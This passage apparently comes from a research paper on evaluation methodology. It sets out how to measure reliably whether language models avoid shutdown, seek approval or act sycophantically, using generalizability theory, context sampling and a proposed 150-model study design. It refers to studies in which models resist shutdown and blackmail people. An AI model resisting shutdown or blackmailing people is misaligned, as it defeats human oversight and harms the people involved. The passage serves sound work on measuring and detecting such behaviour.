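Fine-tunes can count as respondents in a study of how training changes a particular base model, such as the one by Hunter and colleagues. In a study of how language models in general differ, fine-tunes add little because they belong to the same family as their base model.

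Persona prompts should not count as extra language models. Ten language models playing 100 personas each produce 1,000 sets of scores, but a conclusion about differences between language models still rests on a sample of ten. The personas can help check the measures, since a scale that gives similar scores to a persona that fears shutdown and one that welcomes it is unlikely to detect subtler differences.

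### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variance in a score comes from each part of the study's design, then predicts how reliable a different design would be. If every language model faces the same contexts, each score has five parts:

score = overall average + language model + context + (language model × context) + residual

The language model term is how far one language model's average across all possible contexts lies above or below the others'. The interaction is how far it departs from that average in one context, after allowing for the context's effect on everyone. The residual varies from run to run. The generalizability coefficient is the reliability of a language model's average score:

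*G* = Var(language model) / [Var(language model) + Var(interaction) / contexts + Var(residual) / (contexts × runs)]

If the variance is .10 for language models, .30 for their interaction with context and .60 for the residual, then a study with five contexts and ten runs in each has *G* = .10 / (.10 + .06 + .012) = .58.

| Contexts | 1 run each | 10 runs each | 1,000 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | .36 | .58 | .62 |
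| 20 | .69 | .85 | .87 |
| 40 | .82 | .92 | .93 |

With five contexts, no number of runs can raise reliability above .625, because adding runs does not reduce the interaction. Fifty contexts with one run each give a reliability of .85, the same as 20 contexts with ten runs each, with a quarter as many runs in total.

*G* applies to comparisons between language models that faced the same contexts. To judge a language model against a fixed standard, such as resisting shutdown in fewer than 5% of runs, a researcher must also count as error the variation in how much resistance the contexts provoke. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, distinguishes the two uses and calls the stricter coefficient the index of dependability. With a context variance of .20, 20 contexts and ten runs in each, the index is .10 / (.10 + .01 + .015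 + .003) = .78, compared with a *G* of .85.

Hung applied the theory to AI preferences, with prompt formats instead of contexts. Hung asked eight language models about the 15 outcomes, using each of five formats five times. Three language models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, the ranking of outcomes had a generalizability coefficient of .348. Hung projected that doubling the repetitions would raise it only to .378, while doubling the formats would raise it to .516. Reaching .80 would take about 38 formats.

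That projection assumes the formats are random draws from one population, which is doubtful. The rankings from asking a language model to choose and from asking it to predict its choice correlated at .99. Two formats that increased a cost until the language model gave way correlated at .86. But the correlation between forced choice and either cost format was about zero or negative. The five formats therefore behave more like two or three groups, and averaging 38 such formats would give a reliable score whose meaning depended on how many came from each group. A study of goals should report questionnaires, agentic tasks and probes separately instead of averaging them.

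### When the interaction is the finding

In the formula for *G*, the interaction counts as error because it makes a language model's average less certain. But the interaction also contains any evidence that a language model's goal is stronger in some contexts than in others.

Suppose half of the contexts have high stakes and half have low stakes, and stakes account for .10 of the interaction's .30. High stakes shift a language model's tendency above or below its average, and low stakes shift it equally far the other way. The covariance between the tendencies under high and low stakes is then .10 − .10 = 0, so knowing which language models resist shutdown when little is at stake would not help predict which of them resist when a lot is. Yet with 20 contexts and ten runs each, the average score would have a reliability of about .88, and a researcher who reported only that number would miss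 the lack of relationship between the two tendencies.

Gringras's data contain an interaction of this kind. One scaffold split each task among several calls to the language model and combined the results. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score on the sycophancy questions by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's score on the same questions by 18.8. The share of non-sycophantic answers averaged 34.5% over all six language models and four set-ups, almost the same as the 33.8% without a scaffold.

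Before averaging over contexts, researchers should check whether features they chose in advance, such as stakes or the source of the shutdown order, explain the interaction. They can also factor-analyse the scores with contexts as indicators. If the contexts form clear groups, each group needs its own score. Any interaction that remains after this can reasonably count as error.

### Sampling contexts

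The calculations assume that the contexts are a random sample from some population, so the researcher has to define that population. It could be office and programming tasks of at least ten steps in which the language model can use files and email and learns that someone intends to stop or replace it. A definition like "situations involving shutdown" is too vague to sample from.

The researcher next lists the features that vary within this population, including the type of task, the stakes, who orders the shutdown and how clearly the instructions rank the shutdown against the task. The researcher then fills each combination of the most important features with contexts drawn at random from a large pool. Several people should write the pool independently, since one author's scenarios may have similar phrasing. Twenty variations on one template are related just as 20 fine-tunes of one language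 model are, so the same design effect applies.

Contexts that researchers kept because they produced dramatic behaviour are not a representative sample. They can show that a language model is capable of blackmail, but not how often it would blackmail someone. Rare, high-stakes situations may be worth oversampling, but researchers should then give them less weight when estimating averages for ordinary use.

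### A design for a decisive study

The following study would have a reasonable chance of distinguishing the four explanations of a low correlation between measures.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Goals | Avoiding shutdown, finishing the assigned task, deferring to developers, winning user approval |
| Methods | Rated statements, choices between described actions, agentic tasks |
| Indicators | Four for each combination of goal and method, with different wordings or contexts |
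| Contexts | 40, each adapted to offer a decision about every goal |
| Runs | Three for each agentic decision |
| Language models | 150, with three from each of 50 families |

The study includes finishing the task as a goal because it can look like shutdown avoidance, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It includes winning approval because that goal should be largely unrelated to shutdown avoidance. With four goals, the researchers can also test whether a method has more than one bias. Half of the rated statements should be reverse-keyed, and half of the choices should list the options in the opposite order. For open-weight language models, the researchers can add probes and, within each model, correlate the probe readings with behaviour across the 40 contexts.

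Fifty families is a realistic number, since Zierahn and colleagues tested language models from 49. With three language models from each family and a within-family correlation of .5, the 150 language models provide as much information as 75 independent ones. Testing eight from each family would raise this only to 89. The agentic part requires 150 × 40 × 4 × 3 = 72,000 runs, not many more than the evaluations Gringras collected from six language models. With the variances assumed above, agentic scores would have a reliability of .89.

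Seventy-five independent language models are too few for a factor model with all 48 indicators, so the main analysis should use one score for each of the 12 combinations of goal and method. The average correlation between different goals measured by the same method would probably fall between .38 and .62 under method bias and between .02 and .18 under separate constructs, so the study could easily tell these two cases apart. Under method bias, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting that the method matters more than the goal. A reference-method factor model with regularization could serve as a secondary analysis. Invariance tests would detect only large violations.

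Before collecting data, the researchers should simulate the whole study. *OpenWMB*, which describes a set of memory tests for people, did this to choose its sample size. The procedure generates many datasets from a factor model with known parameter values, analyses each one, and checks whether the estimates are unbiased, whether the intervals contain the true values as often as they should, and how often real effects reach significance. For language models, the simulated data should also include families of related models, refusals and scores stuck near zero. The researchers should simulate data under each of the four explanations and count how often the planned analysis picks the right one.

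Simulation also shows what result noise alone would produce. Hung simulated 200 studies in which all the formats measured exactly the same preferences. Because the scores were noisy, the analysis still attributed an average of 28% of the variance specific to each language model to the format. The figure in the real data was 88%, far above that baseline.

The researchers should also publish their predictions in advance. In the table below, "agreement" is the average correlation between different measures of the same goal, and "method overlap" is the average correlation between different goals measured by the same method. For both, the researchers first subtract the average correlation between scores that share neither goal nor method, then correct for random error. The cut-offs are suggestions that the researchers can refine using the simulation.

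| Explanation | Agreement | Method overlap | Further evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| One construct with random error | Above .75 | Below .25 | Uncorrected agreement rises as runs and contexts accumulate |
| One construct with method effects | .25 to .75 | Above .40 | Reversing items or options changes the scores, or training changes one method's scores alone |
| Several constructs, each reliably measured by its own method | Below .25 | Below .25 | Scores repeat across new wordings, and each predicts something outside its own method |
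| No stable construct | Too unreliable to interpret | Too unreliable to interpret | Language models change rank whenever the wording or context changes, however many runs there are |

Results that match no row should count as undecided. The researchers should repeat the analysis leaving out one family at a time, and a conclusion that depends on a single family should also count as undecided.

### A smaller version

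A team with access to only six language models should study each one separately. The six should come from different families and be open-weight, so that the team can use probes and further training. The team could measure shutdown avoidance, task completion and approval-seeking in 100 contexts, with questionnaires, agentic tasks and probes. Running each agentic decision ten times would take 18,000 runs across the six models. Within each language model, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .30 across contexts would run from about .11 to .47. The team could also run the training experiment described earlier to test whether changing a language model's answers changes its actions.

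This study could show whether a particular language model's answers, actions and activations change together. It could not show whether language models that report more shutdown avoidance also resist shutdown more, because with six language models the interval around a correlation of .30 runs from −.68 to .89. It also could not test for a general alignment factor or for invariance between developers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends treating results from very few language models as descriptions of those language models only. Even if the six were a random sample and all showed the same pattern, the share of all language models with that pattern could be as low as about 61%.
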